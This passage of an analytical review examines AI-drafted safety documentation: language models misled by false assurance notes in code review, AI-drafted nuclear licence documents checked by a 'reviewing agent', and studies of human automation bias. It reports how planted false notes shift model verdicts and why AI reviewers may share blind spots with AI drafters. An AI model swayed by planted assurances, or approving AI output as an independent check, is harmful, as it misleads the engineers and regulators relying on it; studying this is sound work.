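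One of the models, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms improved its accuracy on the repaired functions, of which it correctly cleared 79%, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarms led the model to search for the supposedly missing check, which it then found, while the assurances did not prompt a search.

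To compare models that differ in how readily they call code unsafe, Liu and Gao measure how far each kind of false note moves the verdict towards its own claim, relative to a true note about the same operations:

assurance shift = *P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true note)

alarm shift = *P*(flawed | false alarm) − *P*(flawed | true note)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The first shift is calculated on flawed functions and the second on repaired ones. Assuming every answer from deepseek-chat contained a verdict, its "safe" verdicts on flawed functions rose from 25% to 36%, a shift of +0.11, and its "flawed" verdicts on repaired functions fell from 33% to 21%, a shift of −0.12. The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, or 0.23. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would score zero.

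Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances reduced flaw detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven. The effect is not universal, since two of the first four configurations found nearly nine in ten flaws regardless of the notes. But those two tended to call functions flawed in general, including most of the repaired ones that came with true notes.

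Liu and Gao studied single functions with fabricated notes, and the size of the effect could be quite different for safety arguments. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because an assurance case consists almost entirely of statements like the false note about line 12, such as "The calibration certificate confirms that the monitor is accurate." These statements are also harder to check than the note, because the reviewer has to find another document and understand what it covers.

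Warning the models in the prompt did not reliably help. The instruction that worked best at first failed on new data. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the model which notes were false. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

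A reviewing tool for assurance cases could work in the same way. For the drone, it would open the test report, extract the temperature, the age of the battery and the type of flight, and only then compare them with the claim. This would make the tool more useful but not an independent check, because the drafting and reviewing models may still share blind spots. An engineer can safely use the possible problems a second model flags, as long as its approval doesn't replace anyone's reading of the evidence.

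### Nuclear licence documents

AI drafting is appealing in nuclear licensing because applications involve so much documentation. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent over 250,000 staff hours reviewing one application, from the reactor developer NuScale, and evaluated about two million pages. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate the engineering and safety analysis reports that go into applications for construction permits and operating licences. The laboratory says that the tool assembles documents from existing material but performs no analyses, and that people then verify the documents.

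The line between assembling and analysing is not always clear, because an AI tool can change a safety claim without calculating anything. For example, an engineering report might conclude that a reactor's backup cooling will last 72 hours if the outside air stays below 38 °C, while the draft licence document says only that it will last 72 hours. A language model could plausibly make this mistake. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites research showing that widely used models tend to overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and dropping a condition is one way to do that.

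The evidence so far is mostly about speed. The fissionstack blog post *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* discusses a DOE announcement that AI had produced 208 pages of licensing material in one day. A human team would typically take four to six weeks. If these figures are right, the tool cut drafting time by at least 95%, counting a week as five working days.

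A person still has to check the pages. The NuScale review averaged eight pages per staff hour, and at that rate 208 pages would take 26 hours, or more than three working days. This is a rough guide, because the NRC's hours include much more than reading. The one-day figure also doesn't account for any errors in the pages, or for problems the human team would have found in the source documents during its four to six weeks.

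According to the blog post, the DOE announcement also said that "a reviewing agent" would check AI-generated documents against NRC guidance and confirm that they were ready to submit. This agent, another AI system, may be good at finding missing sections, but it could miss that the cooling claim lacks its temperature limit, because the sentence looks complete without it.

### Regulators and critics

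Under US rules, information that an applicant gives the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects, so an applicant cannot blame an AI tool for a false statement. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published joint principles on AI. Under these principles, the level of concern depends on how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the AI system acts. The principles mainly cover AI that operators might use in nuclear activities, and they don't set a test for safety documents drafted by a language model. By their logic, a document that an AI tool drafts and an engineer checks sentence by sentence is a smaller concern than one that AI tools both write and approve.

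The strongest opposition comes from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, which wants the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. It argues that these systems are often inaccurate and that even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes what the institute calls the undermining of nuclear regulation in the service of AI. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf both support nuclear energy. In the institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe "because we spend a lot of time doing the licensing" and learning from what goes wrong. In the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf objects to slides that she says go as far as eliminating human intervention, and takes them as evidence that using generative AI for licensing is now Department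 of Energy strategy.

The argument about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because one of the institute's sources is a 2024 paper on short factual questions, and a tool that works from a project's own documents could have a very different error rate. Guerra's point about time is stronger, and similar to Bloomfield's. If engineers find problems while compiling a safety report, a tool that compiles it in a day removes an opportunity to find them, even if every sentence it writes is accurate. But a complete ban would also rule out uses that seem plainly helpful, such as searching thousands of pages for two documents that give different capacities for the same valve.

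### Idaho's plan to test the drafts

No independent study of the quality of AI-drafted nuclear licence documents appears to have been published. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe Idaho National Laboratory's plan for its own test, but no results appear to be public. They suggest that the approach could cut both drafting and regulatory review by as much as 50%, but the test has yet to support that hope.

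The test uses DOME, a facility in Idaho for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. DOME already has an approved preliminary documented safety analysis, which describes the facility, its safety systems and its possible accidents. The Microsoft tool will generate a new version of this document, at first from uploaded files, later from a central database that records how items of information relate to each other, and finally from the project's live design data. Using live data could prevent a common error, in which a safety document quotes a figure that the designers have since changed.

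The laboratory's evaluation team will first check the draft for invented content, wrong units and missing sections, and test whether its content changes when the tool regenerates it. Nuclear safety analysts will then score the draft against a checklist and compare it with the approved version. These analysts must have no connection with the people who wrote the original. Later, the tool will produce the document in a different format, and DOE staff will conduct a mock review using the criteria for real submissions. If the document meets those criteria, the laboratory will count the study as a success.

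The approved reference and the independent experts make this a much better test than a comparison of page counts. But the team will choose the sources for each section by consulting the approved document and the people who wrote it, who have already decided which accidents to analyse and which reports matter. The developer of a new reactor has no approved document to work from, so a good result at DOME would show that the tool can write up a finished safety analysis, but not that it can help with an unfinished one.

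The mock review also depends on how well the reviewers detect errors. The laboratory could measure this by planting errors in the draft, for example by removing the temperature limit from a cooling claim or citing a test of the wrong pump. If the team planted 20 errors and the reviewers found 12, a draft that passed the review might still contain 40% of its original errors. Planting the same errors in a document written by people would show whether reviewers miss more of them when the text comes from a language model.

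## Studies of people checking AI output

The reviewers in Idaho's planned test, like the engineers in most of the earlier cases, have to notice errors in a draft that software wrote. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use advice from machines, but few involve engineering, and those mostly study people designing something with an AI's help rather than reviewing a finished design.

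### Design teams with an AI assistant

Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, compared teams designing truss bridges (built from straight bars joined at their ends) with and without help from a deep learning AI. Team members worked remotely, and the researchers abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI helped the weaker teams only until the change, and it made the stronger teams do worse throughout.

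The AI itself was good at the task. McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023) write in *Focus and Modality* that it could design bridges more effectively than people. In their account, the better designers became lethargic, relying too much on the AI and too little on their own insights. Designers in the stronger teams found the work less mentally demanding with the AI and had what Zhang and colleagues call an "illusion of success". (A summary on the university's website, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, blames cognitive overload instead, which is hard to reconcile with lower mental demand.)

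An engineer's feeling that an AI tool helps is therefore poor evidence that it does. Yet most of the studies reviewed in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) measure the interaction by users' perceptions, trust and attitudes.

Later experiments by overlapping research groups were more encouraging. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with an AI performed better and adapted better to disruptions. McComb and colleagues explain that the AI took over some tasks, which left people more time to think. In *Adaptation Through Communication*, Xu, Hong and colleagues compared all-human teams of five with teams in which AI agents replaced two of the people, and changed the market conditions halfway through. The mixed teams made about as much profit as the all-human teams in both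 halves, even though nobody had trained the agents for the second problem.

The AI's role may explain the difference. In the bridge experiment, the AI worked on the same problem as the designers, so they could stop thinking and still have a design to submit. In the later experiments, it did part of the team's work and people still had to do the rest. But the experiments also used different problems and AI systems, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. All the experiments scored the quality of the design, and none measured whether people caught a planted fault.

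Another set of truss experiments comes closer to design review, because the participants had to judge the AI's suggestions. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* describes one in which 100 mechanical engineering students, all of whom had taken a mechanics course, each worked through 33 problems. The AI's ability could vary without warning. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, designers often misjudge the AI's ability or their own, so they follow it at the wrong times and produce bad designs. They also tended to blame themselves when the AI performed poorly, which lowered their confidence and could make them more willing to follow its next bad suggestion.

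Wang et al. summarise studies of design teams comparing and selecting concepts, and report that AI-assisted evaluation can improve decisions, often by making comparisons faster and judgments more stable. The benefit depends on the task and on how the team runs the evaluation. Unlike someone choosing between two concepts, a reviewer looking for a missing hazard has nothing to compare the draft with.

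### Relying on AI test agents

*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) is a position paper about AI programs that write and run software tests, report the results and hand work to one another. It has no participants or data, so it can't show how often engineers rely too much on these programs. Enoiu acknowledges that the claims remain a matter of interpretation without case studies.

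The paper is still useful because it lists 12 forms of overreliance to look for. For example, an engineer may accept the goal an agent has chosen for a test without asking whether it is the right one, accept expected results that have little support, or assume that the agent will ask for help when it needs it.

Enoiu illustrates the problem with an industrial control system whose requirements have just changed. Agent A rewrites the tests for the new limits and asks agent B to check how the inputs affect each other. B reports no failures, but it has tried only single interactions. Agent C flags an important untested combination, but the summary omits it. An engineer who reads "no failures" learns almost nothing about that combination, even though the statement is true.

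Enoiu proposes measuring overreliance by giving engineers software with known, naturally occurring faults and recording how often they accept a false claim, open the evidence behind it or override the AI agent. Researchers could use the same measures for hazard tables and safety arguments.

### No controlled trial of AI-assisted hazard analysis

No controlled trial appears to have compared engineers doing hazard analysis with and without AI, and the same is probably true of formal design review. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work on language models in safety engineering consists mainly of case studies and system descriptions.

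The few studies with human participants address other questions. In *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024), ten people looked up information in an existing FMEA using either a chatbot or a spreadsheet. *Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and Lenarduzzi, 2024) compared two experts with language models at risk analysis, with three other experts judging the results, but did not compare people working with and without AI assistance. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 volunteers acted as operators responding to alarms in a simulated plant control room, 23 of them with an AI system to support their decisions. That task requires quick reactions more than a patient search for what could go wrong.

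The closest match comes from computer security, where analysts list the ways an attacker could do harm, much as safety engineers list hazards. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) gave 41 master's students four and a half hours of training, then asked them to decide which threats on a list were real. The list covered two software systems, and half of the threats were bogus. One group could use GPT-3.5, another had a diagram of how data moves through the system, a third had both, and a fourth had neither. Mbaka and Tuma expected that people who trusted the model's first answer would accept more bogus threats.

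This study was a pilot for a larger experiment with practitioners. With about ten students in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large effect. The task also tests only whether people can reject a wrong entry on a list, not whether they notice that an entry is missing. A larger experiment with the same task would still have this limitation.

A trial of hazard analysis would need more people, though not an impossible number. Suppose each engineer examines one design that contains one planted hazard, and engineers without AI find it 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of engineers needed in each group is roughly

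*n* = 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The trial would need nearly 160 engineers in total. If AI lowered the rate only to 70%, each group would need about 290. Planting several hazards per engineer would reduce the number of engineers needed. A large car or aircraft manufacturer has enough engineers to run such a trial.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

All the other evidence on how people check AI output comes from outside safety engineering, and much of it comes from participants with no professional stake in whether the answer was right.

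In one of the largest workplace experiments, involving 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's range. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical model of how AI drafts could degrade safety analysis, cites this as direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether AI helps. The result is at least as much evidence that the choice of task matters. That choice is difficult for engineers because tasks inside and outside the AI's range can be next to each other on the same form. In SAFARI, the models named the people at risk very well but rated controllability very badly.

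The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data taken from company reports. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that the participants, recruited online, each worked through ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They saw a figure labelled as coming from an AI and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers planted four types of error that language models commonly make on this task, and compared participants' answers with labels agreed by experts.

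People were less likely to correct a wrong figure when correcting it took extra effort. They were also less likely to correct one if they had a favourable attitude to AI, which a seemingly unrelated survey had measured a week earlier. The first result applies to engineering software. If a reviewer can accept a row of an AI-drafted FMEA with one click but has to write a new row to reject it, the form encourages acceptance. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

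An older experiment is more relevant to missing hazards. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts marked and labelled medical concepts in clinical notes, some of them with suggestions from software. They accepted more than 99% of correct suggestions. The median user accepted only 17% of wrong labels, but participants were worse at removing suggestions that marked the wrong words. In one condition, they kept 33% of these on average, and even the most careful kept 16%.

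The largest concern is that users with suggestions marked fewer of the nontrivial items that the software had left out, with a median of 58%, compared with 74% for users without suggestions. In exit surveys, the users with suggestions gave the opposite impression of their own initiative, so they too misjudged the tool's effect on them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when a draft is worth having. Unaided users found 89% of the items that the software could suggest correctly, so suggestions improved that part of the work. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and engineers behave exactly like these users:

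| | Draft lists 80 of the 100 hazards | Draft lists 50 of the 100 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the draft | 91 | 79 |
| Found without the draft | 86 | 82 |
| Omitted from the draft and missed by engineers using it | 8 | 21 |
| The same hazards, missed by engineers without the draft | 5 | 13 |

The draft increases the total number of hazards found only if it lists more than about 62% of them. When it lists 80, the engineers find five more hazards overall but miss three more of those the draft left out. If the draft omits rare and unusual hazards, as language models tend to, the design could be less safe even though the engineers found more hazards in total. The 62% is only a rough indication, because the calculation treats medians as averages and medical terms as hazards.

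### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Several earlier cases suggested that an engineer should write down loads, expected test results or hazards before reading the AI's version. Two recent experiments had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, though in medicine and military identification rather than engineering.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. The important question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with an incorrect one.

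In the study, automation bias occurred in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start. Time pressure left the rate at about 7% but made the errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants identified something, received advice and could then change their answer. The rate of automation bias, defined as switching from one's own answer to follow incorrect advice, was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

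In these experiments, people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first didn't fully protect even experts from following wrong advice, and it may make people too attached to their first answer. An engineer who dismisses a valid hazard from the model because it wasn't on their own list loses the benefit of the second check. The experiments don't show how much answering first helps, because they didn't measure how often the same people would have followed wrong advice if they had seen it at the outset.

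A better reason for engineers to answer first, which doesn't depend on these percentages, is that a hazard they have already written down stays on the page even if the AI's draft omits it. Someone would have to delete it deliberately, and another reviewer could ask why. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from long before language models. Votta found that software reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone rather than in the inspection meeting.

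### Other remedies tested on people

Telling people how to check seems to help more than telling them to be careful. According to Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, people given tools for examining an AI system's decisions found some flaws in its reasoning, but they found markedly more once the researchers told them to use the tools in a structured way. This supports structured methods such as HAZOP. However, the participants were looking for errors in what the AI had done, so the study is weaker evidence that structure helps people find hazards the AI had not accounted for.

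Another remedy is for the AI to give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians. Withholding answers reduced the overall harm from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present. Engineers could miss hazards in the same way if the AI leaves cells blank in a hazard table, because a blank cell can look like a finding of no hazard, especially if the other cells are full. The tool should label these cells "not analysed", and somebody should have the job of filling them.

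Short training courses are cheap, but their tests have little to do with engineering. In *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), 76 of 151 adults took a three-minute lesson on AI threats, and all 151 then answered 18 questions on topics such as spotting AI-generated phishing messages. A better score on such a test wouldn't show that an engineer will question a plausible hazard analysis six months later.

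### Twice as many code changes to review

Experiments usually give people a fixed number of items to check, but in practice AI also increases that number. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers and found that the number of code changes they submitted rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The merge rate (the share of changes accepted into the product) and the revert rate (the share developers later undid) both stayed flat.

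This is real field data, and it rules out the most alarming possibility, a sudden flood of changes so bad that teams had to undo them. It is tempting to go further and conclude that review was as good as before. But a revert happens only if a fault gets into the code, gets past the reviewer, causes a problem that somebody notices, and leads that person to undo the change instead of writing a fix. A shift at one of these stages can cancel a shift at another. Three invented cases show how:

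| Per 100 submitted changes | Faulty | Share caught in review | Faults that escape | Escaped faults later reverted | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 80% | 2 | Half | 1 |
| With AI, better code and weaker review | 5 | 60% | 2 | Half | 1 |
| With AI, same code and weaker review | 10 | 60% | 4 | A quarter | 1 |

All three cases have a revert rate of about 1%. In the second, users are no worse off per change, although review has become weaker. In the third, twice as many faults reach users, but developers are more likely to patch a fault than to undo the change, or they have less time to look for faults. The revert rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases from one in which nothing has changed.

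The flat merge rate also doesn't show whether reviewers are as careful as before, because they could accept the same share of changes after only a glance. If total review hours stayed the same, each change would get less than half the review time it used to. Even that wouldn't prove that review had become less thorough, since smaller changes need less time.

When a team makes more changes, a flat revert rate still means more reverts. If the number of changes doubles and the rate stays at 1%, twice as many faults have caused enough trouble for someone to undo the change.

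Other studies of code review give some reason for concern. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that AI assistants speed up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but AI-generated changes need more rounds of review than changes written by people. They also cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. A team that judged review quality by the number of comments would count this as an improvement.

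To learn whether review quality had declined, a company would have to measure directly what share of faults reviewers catch, for example by planting known faults. It could also have a second team re-examine some accepted changes without knowing which ones AI wrote.

### How much better the designs must be

The effect of volume on safety is easy to calculate. If engineers submit *N* designs, a share *f* of them is faulty and review catches a share *c* of the faulty ones, the number of faulty designs that escape is

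*E* = *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a firm produces 100 designs a year, 10% are faulty and review catches 80% of those. Then two faulty designs escape. If AI doubles the output and the same reviewers, with more to read, catch only 60%, the number rises to eight:

| | Designs | Faulty | Caught in review | Faulty designs that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| Output doubles, review holds | 200 | 10% | 80% | 4 |
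| Output doubles, review weakens | 200 | 10% | 60% | 8 |
| The same, with better designs | 200 | 2.5% | 60% | 2 |

To release only two faulty designs again, the firm would have to cut the fault rate from 10% to 2.5%. Even an AI tool that halved the engineers' fault rate would leave the firm releasing four faulty designs. Alternatively, the firm could leave the fault rate at 10% and improve review until it catches 90% of faulty designs, which would mean hiring more reviewers or adding another independent check.

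The rates are invented, but an 80% detection rate is optimistic for review. Kamalı and colleagues report that Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections in 1976, found that these inspections could detect up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. Those inspections used trained moderators, checklists and meetings, and few teams now review code so thoroughly.

The total number of faults can be a misleading measure if each design serves different people, because a firm that makes twice as many products will naturally have more faults and may also do twice as much good. But the risk per design also doubles here, from 2% to 4%, so each customer is worse off. If the extra output consists of more revisions of the same braking software, the same drivers are exposed to all of the additional faults.

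### Which findings apply to safety engineers

Unlike most participants in these experiments, safety engineers are trained in the subject, may have to sign for the result, and usually have weeks rather than minutes to check it. There is evidence that training and accountability help.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on automation bias. Nine found the bias, while four, all using domain experts on tasks suited to their work, did not. When experts did show the bias in a realistic task, it was much weaker. Many of the experiments with clear bias used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The cadets' lower rate in *What is Human in Judgment?* is consistent with this pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias appears to vary with accountability,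 the task and the interface.

Safety engineers would therefore probably accept wrong entries less often than the 2,784 annotators in the experiment did. But the finding about effort probably applies to engineers too, at least in direction, because they are also busy and their corrections take longer.

Expertise is less of a safeguard against omissions in a draft. The people who marked fewer of the unsuggested items in clinical notes were domain experts, and the better bridge designers lost most from using the AI. Knowing a subject well helps a reader spot a wrong statement, but to find an omission even an expert has to look beyond the draft, and these experiments suggest that having a draft makes that less likely.

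Giving reviewers more time may help less than expected. The pathology experts overturned correct judgments just as often without time pressure, although their errors were smaller. A safety engineer has more time only if the project keeps its pre-AI schedule, which a manager who bought the tool to save time may not allow.

Engineers doing safety work could over-rely on AI more than participants in laboratory studies do, for two reasons. First, experimenters plant errors often enough to count them, so participants see wrong advice regularly. An engineer whose tool gives 49 sound entries for every bad one has much more reason to stop checking. Second, engineers rarely learn that they missed a hazard. A software developer may hear about a fault the next day, but a hazard missing from a car's analysis might not cause an accident for years, if ever, while the engineer's trust in the tool keeps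 growing.

### Loss of skill

The bridge experiment does not show that relying on AI drafts reduces people's ability to design without them. The designers did worse while the AI was available, and they are very unlikely to have lost their skill within a single experiment. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the AI away after months of use and compare people's unaided work with their unaided work from before.

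UXmatters' *Designing AI for Human Expertise* (2025) describes a study by Gerlich of 666 people, and reports that heavy AI use significantly reduced their critical thinking because they handed tasks to the tools instead of working through problems. Younger participants depended on AI more and had lower scores. But a link between AI use and lower scores at one point in time doesn't establish which caused the other. People who dislike working through problems have a good reason to use AI heavily, and younger people may score lower for reasons unrelated to AI.

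For safety engineering, the more immediate risk may be skills that people never acquire. A graduate who has only edited AI drafts lacks the knowledge of past failures that an engineer with 20 years of hazard analysis can check a draft against. Kamalı and colleagues cite a similar concern in software, that AI use can spread faster than developers learn to review and debug. IStructE advises keeping the most junior engineers off AI tools until they understand the process themselves, which addresses this risk, though the advice is based on professional judgment and not on a trial.

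A firm could collect better evidence from its own work. Every engineer could do, say, one hazard analysis in five without AI, and a colleague could score it against a list of known hazards. Within a few years, the firm would see whether unaided performance was falling. The exercise would also give junior engineers practice in finding hazards themselves.

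## A model of how AI drafts could degrade safety analysis

The experiments on people suggest that reading a draft makes them less likely to notice what it omits, but nobody has measured this effect in safety engineers. *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper by Siddique from March 2026, tries to model how large the effect could be. The title refers to how an engineer's thinking narrows after reading an AI-generated analysis. Siddique chose the model's numbers to illustrate plausible conditions and states that they do not come from measurements of safety engineering, so the results depend on assumptions and do not establish how much worse real reviews become.

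### Four ways a draft can narrow a review

Suppose a language model drafts the FMEA for the pump bracket. It lists cracked welds, loose bolts and worn rubber mounts, but omits stones thrown up by the front wheels. Siddique describes four mechanisms that could stop a reviewer from adding the stones:

- Framing: the draft goes through the bracket part by part, so the reviewer thinks about parts and not about the road. Siddique assumes that 80% of the possible failures stay within the reviewer's reach.
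- Attention: the reviewer spends 70% of the effort checking the draft's entries, which leaves 30% for finding new ones.
- Self-doubt: the reviewer thinks of the stones, wonders why such a thorough draft would omit them, and drops the idea. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of the findings that disagree with the AI.
- Time pressure: the draft took minutes, so a manager cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24, or 60% of the original time.

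### The formula for AI-first work

In the arrangement that Siddique considers the most common, the AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it. For one reviewer, the expected share of hazards found is

*Q* = *q*_AI + (1 − *q*_AI) · α · γ · *q*_h

*q*_AI is the share of hazards that the AI finds, and *q*_h is the share that an engineer would find unaided. α is the product of the factors for framing, attention and self-doubt, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. γ is the share of the original time that remains, 0.6. The formula assumes that the reviewer keeps every valid hazard in the draft and then finds some that the draft missed.

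Siddique sets *q*_AI at 0.65 and *q*_h at 0.85. If the bracket has 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and omits 35. A reviewer at full ability would find about 30 of those 35, and each mechanism lowers that number:

| Mechanisms included | Omitted hazards that the reviewer finds | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 95 |
| Framing | 24 | 89 |
| Framing and attention | 7 | 72 |
| Framing, attention and self-doubt | 5 | 70 |
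| All four | 3 | 68 |

The engineer and the AI together find 68 hazards, while the engineer alone would have found 85. The analysis would be worse even if every line of the AI's draft were correct.

### Three other ways of working

Engineers can also analyse the design separately from the AI and merge the lists afterwards. Siddique's formula for *k* engineers is

*Q* = 1 − ρ*s* − (1 − ρ)(1 − *q*_h)^*k* (1 − *q*_AI)

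where ρ is the correlation between the analysts' errors and *s* is the chance of a shared blind spot. With ρ at 0.3, *s* at 0.4 and three engineers, *Q* is 0.88.

A third option is to give the AI only clerical work, such as formatting tables and looking up clauses in standards. But a task that looks clerical can contain a safety decision. For example, a tool might tidy a table by merging two failures that need different safeguards. The formula is *Q* = *q*_h(1 − εδ), where ε is the chance of such a mistake and δ is the share of hazards it could affect. Siddique sets ε at 0.03 and δ at 0.5, which gives *Q* = 0.84, and assumes that the clerical work takes 30% less time.

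Finally, the engineer can finish an analysis before the AI looks for anything missing:

*Q* = *q*_h + (1 − *q*_h) · *A* · (1 − *R*) · *q*_AI

*A* is the share of the AI's valid additions that the engineer accepts, and *R* measures how far the engineer's list narrows the AI's search. When *A* is 0.7 and *R* is 0.3, *Q* is 0.90, the best of the four.

### Errors in the comparison

Siddique also derives how good the AI must be for AI-first work to match an unaided engineer:

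*q*_AI ≥ *q*_h(1 − αγ) ÷ (1 − αγ*q*_h)

The first version of the paper gives the threshold as 0.74, but the paper's own values give 0.85 × 0.899 ÷ 0.914, or about 0.84. An AI that found 74% of hazards would bring the total to only 0.76, nine points below the unaided engineer. The mistake matters because Siddique wants safety assessors to use this threshold to decide whether to accept an AI-first analysis.

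Siddique also attributes the whole gap between AI-first work (0.68) and merged lists (0.88) to the way people and AI work together, but the first figure comes from one engineer and the second from three. Three engineers working AI-first would reach about 0.73, so about a quarter of the gap comes from the number of people.

If the shared blind spots stay the same, removing the AI from the merged lists lowers the 0.88 by only about 0.2 percentage points, because three engineers who each miss 15% independently leave very little for it to find. Nearly all the remaining misses come from the term ρ*s*, which is fixed at 12% with or without an AI. The best reason to add an AI is that it might notice something that engineers with similar training all overlook, but the formula can't be used to test this because it holds that term fixed.

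With one engineer, the same formula gives 0.84. This can't be right, because the merged list contains everything the engineer found, which is already 0.85 of the hazards. The shared-blind-spot term has in effect lowered the engineer's own ability to about 0.78. The partial-dependence formula from nuclear plant analysis avoids this problem. At its "high" setting, an AI that misses 35% of all hazards would miss 67.5% of those the engineer missed. Together they would find about 0.90 of the hazards. That is as good as Siddique's figure for human-first work, with one engineer instead of three.

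Alone, the four mechanisms would lower the result by about 6, 21, 9 and 12 percentage points, or 48 in total. Multiplied together, they lower it by 27, because each acts only on what the others have left. Siddique also claims that the mechanisms multiply to cause far more harm than adding them up would suggest, which is wrong if adding them up means summing these separate losses. The multiplication may still overstate the harm if the mechanisms overlap. For example, a reviewer who never thinks about the road because of the draft's layout also spends less effort looking beyond the draft, and the model would count that twice.

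The human-first formula only adds to *q*_h, so the AI cannot make the result worse in this model. But an engineer who knows that an AI will look for omissions afterwards may search less carefully. If that lowered the engineer's own share from 85% to below 78%, the benefit of the AI's additions would disappear.

### How much a distracted reviewer still finds

The assumption that does the most damage in the table above is that a reviewer with 30% of the effort finds 30% as much. People usually find the obvious hazards first and then need longer for each new one. A simple curve for this is

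share found = 1 − e^(−*kt*)

where *t* is the effort, with 1 as the full amount. To give 0.85 at full effort, *k* must be about 1.9. At 30% effort, the curve gives 0.43, which is about half of what the engineer would find with full effort.

Time pressure should go through the same curve, since it also reduces effort. The reviewer has 30% of 60%, or 18%, of the original effort, and the curve gives 0.29 for that. After framing and self-doubt, the reviewer finds 16% of the hazards that the draft omitted, compared with 9% in Siddique's version. The total rises from 0.68 to 0.71, which is still well below 0.85. (The hazards an AI omits may also be harder than average, which would push the figure back down.)

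The model can be reduced to a single question: after reading a draft, how much of their ability to find the omitted hazards do reviewers keep? With Siddique's values for the AI and the engineer, AI-first work breaks even when reviewers keep 67% of it. Siddique's parameters imply that they keep 10%. The results of the experiment on clinical notes, 58% with suggestions and 74% without, imply about 78%:

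| Source of the assumption | Ability that reviewers keep | Hazards found with AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Siddique's parameters | 10% | 0.68 |
| Siddique's parameters with diminishing returns | 19% | 0.71 |
| Break-even point | 67% | 0.85 |
| Experiment on clinical notes | 78% | 0.88 |

The last row would make AI-first work slightly better than an unaided engineer's. It comes from medians in a different kind of task, where nobody had cut the time by 40%, so it doesn't refute Siddique, but it is a measurement that falls on the other side of the break-even point. The AI's value of 0.65 is equally uncertain. For example, Wu and colleagues' SAFARI test gave its models the hazard, so it didn't measure how many hazards they would find.

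After these corrections, the model no longer supports the original estimate of the effect's size or the claim that AI-first work usually makes safety analysis worse. A draft without errors can still reduce the total number of hazards found, and is more likely to do so when the AI is weak or the manager has cut the schedule. Human-first work still outperforms AI-first work in every row of the table, provided that the engineer's first analysis is as careful as an unaided one, but its lead in the last row is less than two points.

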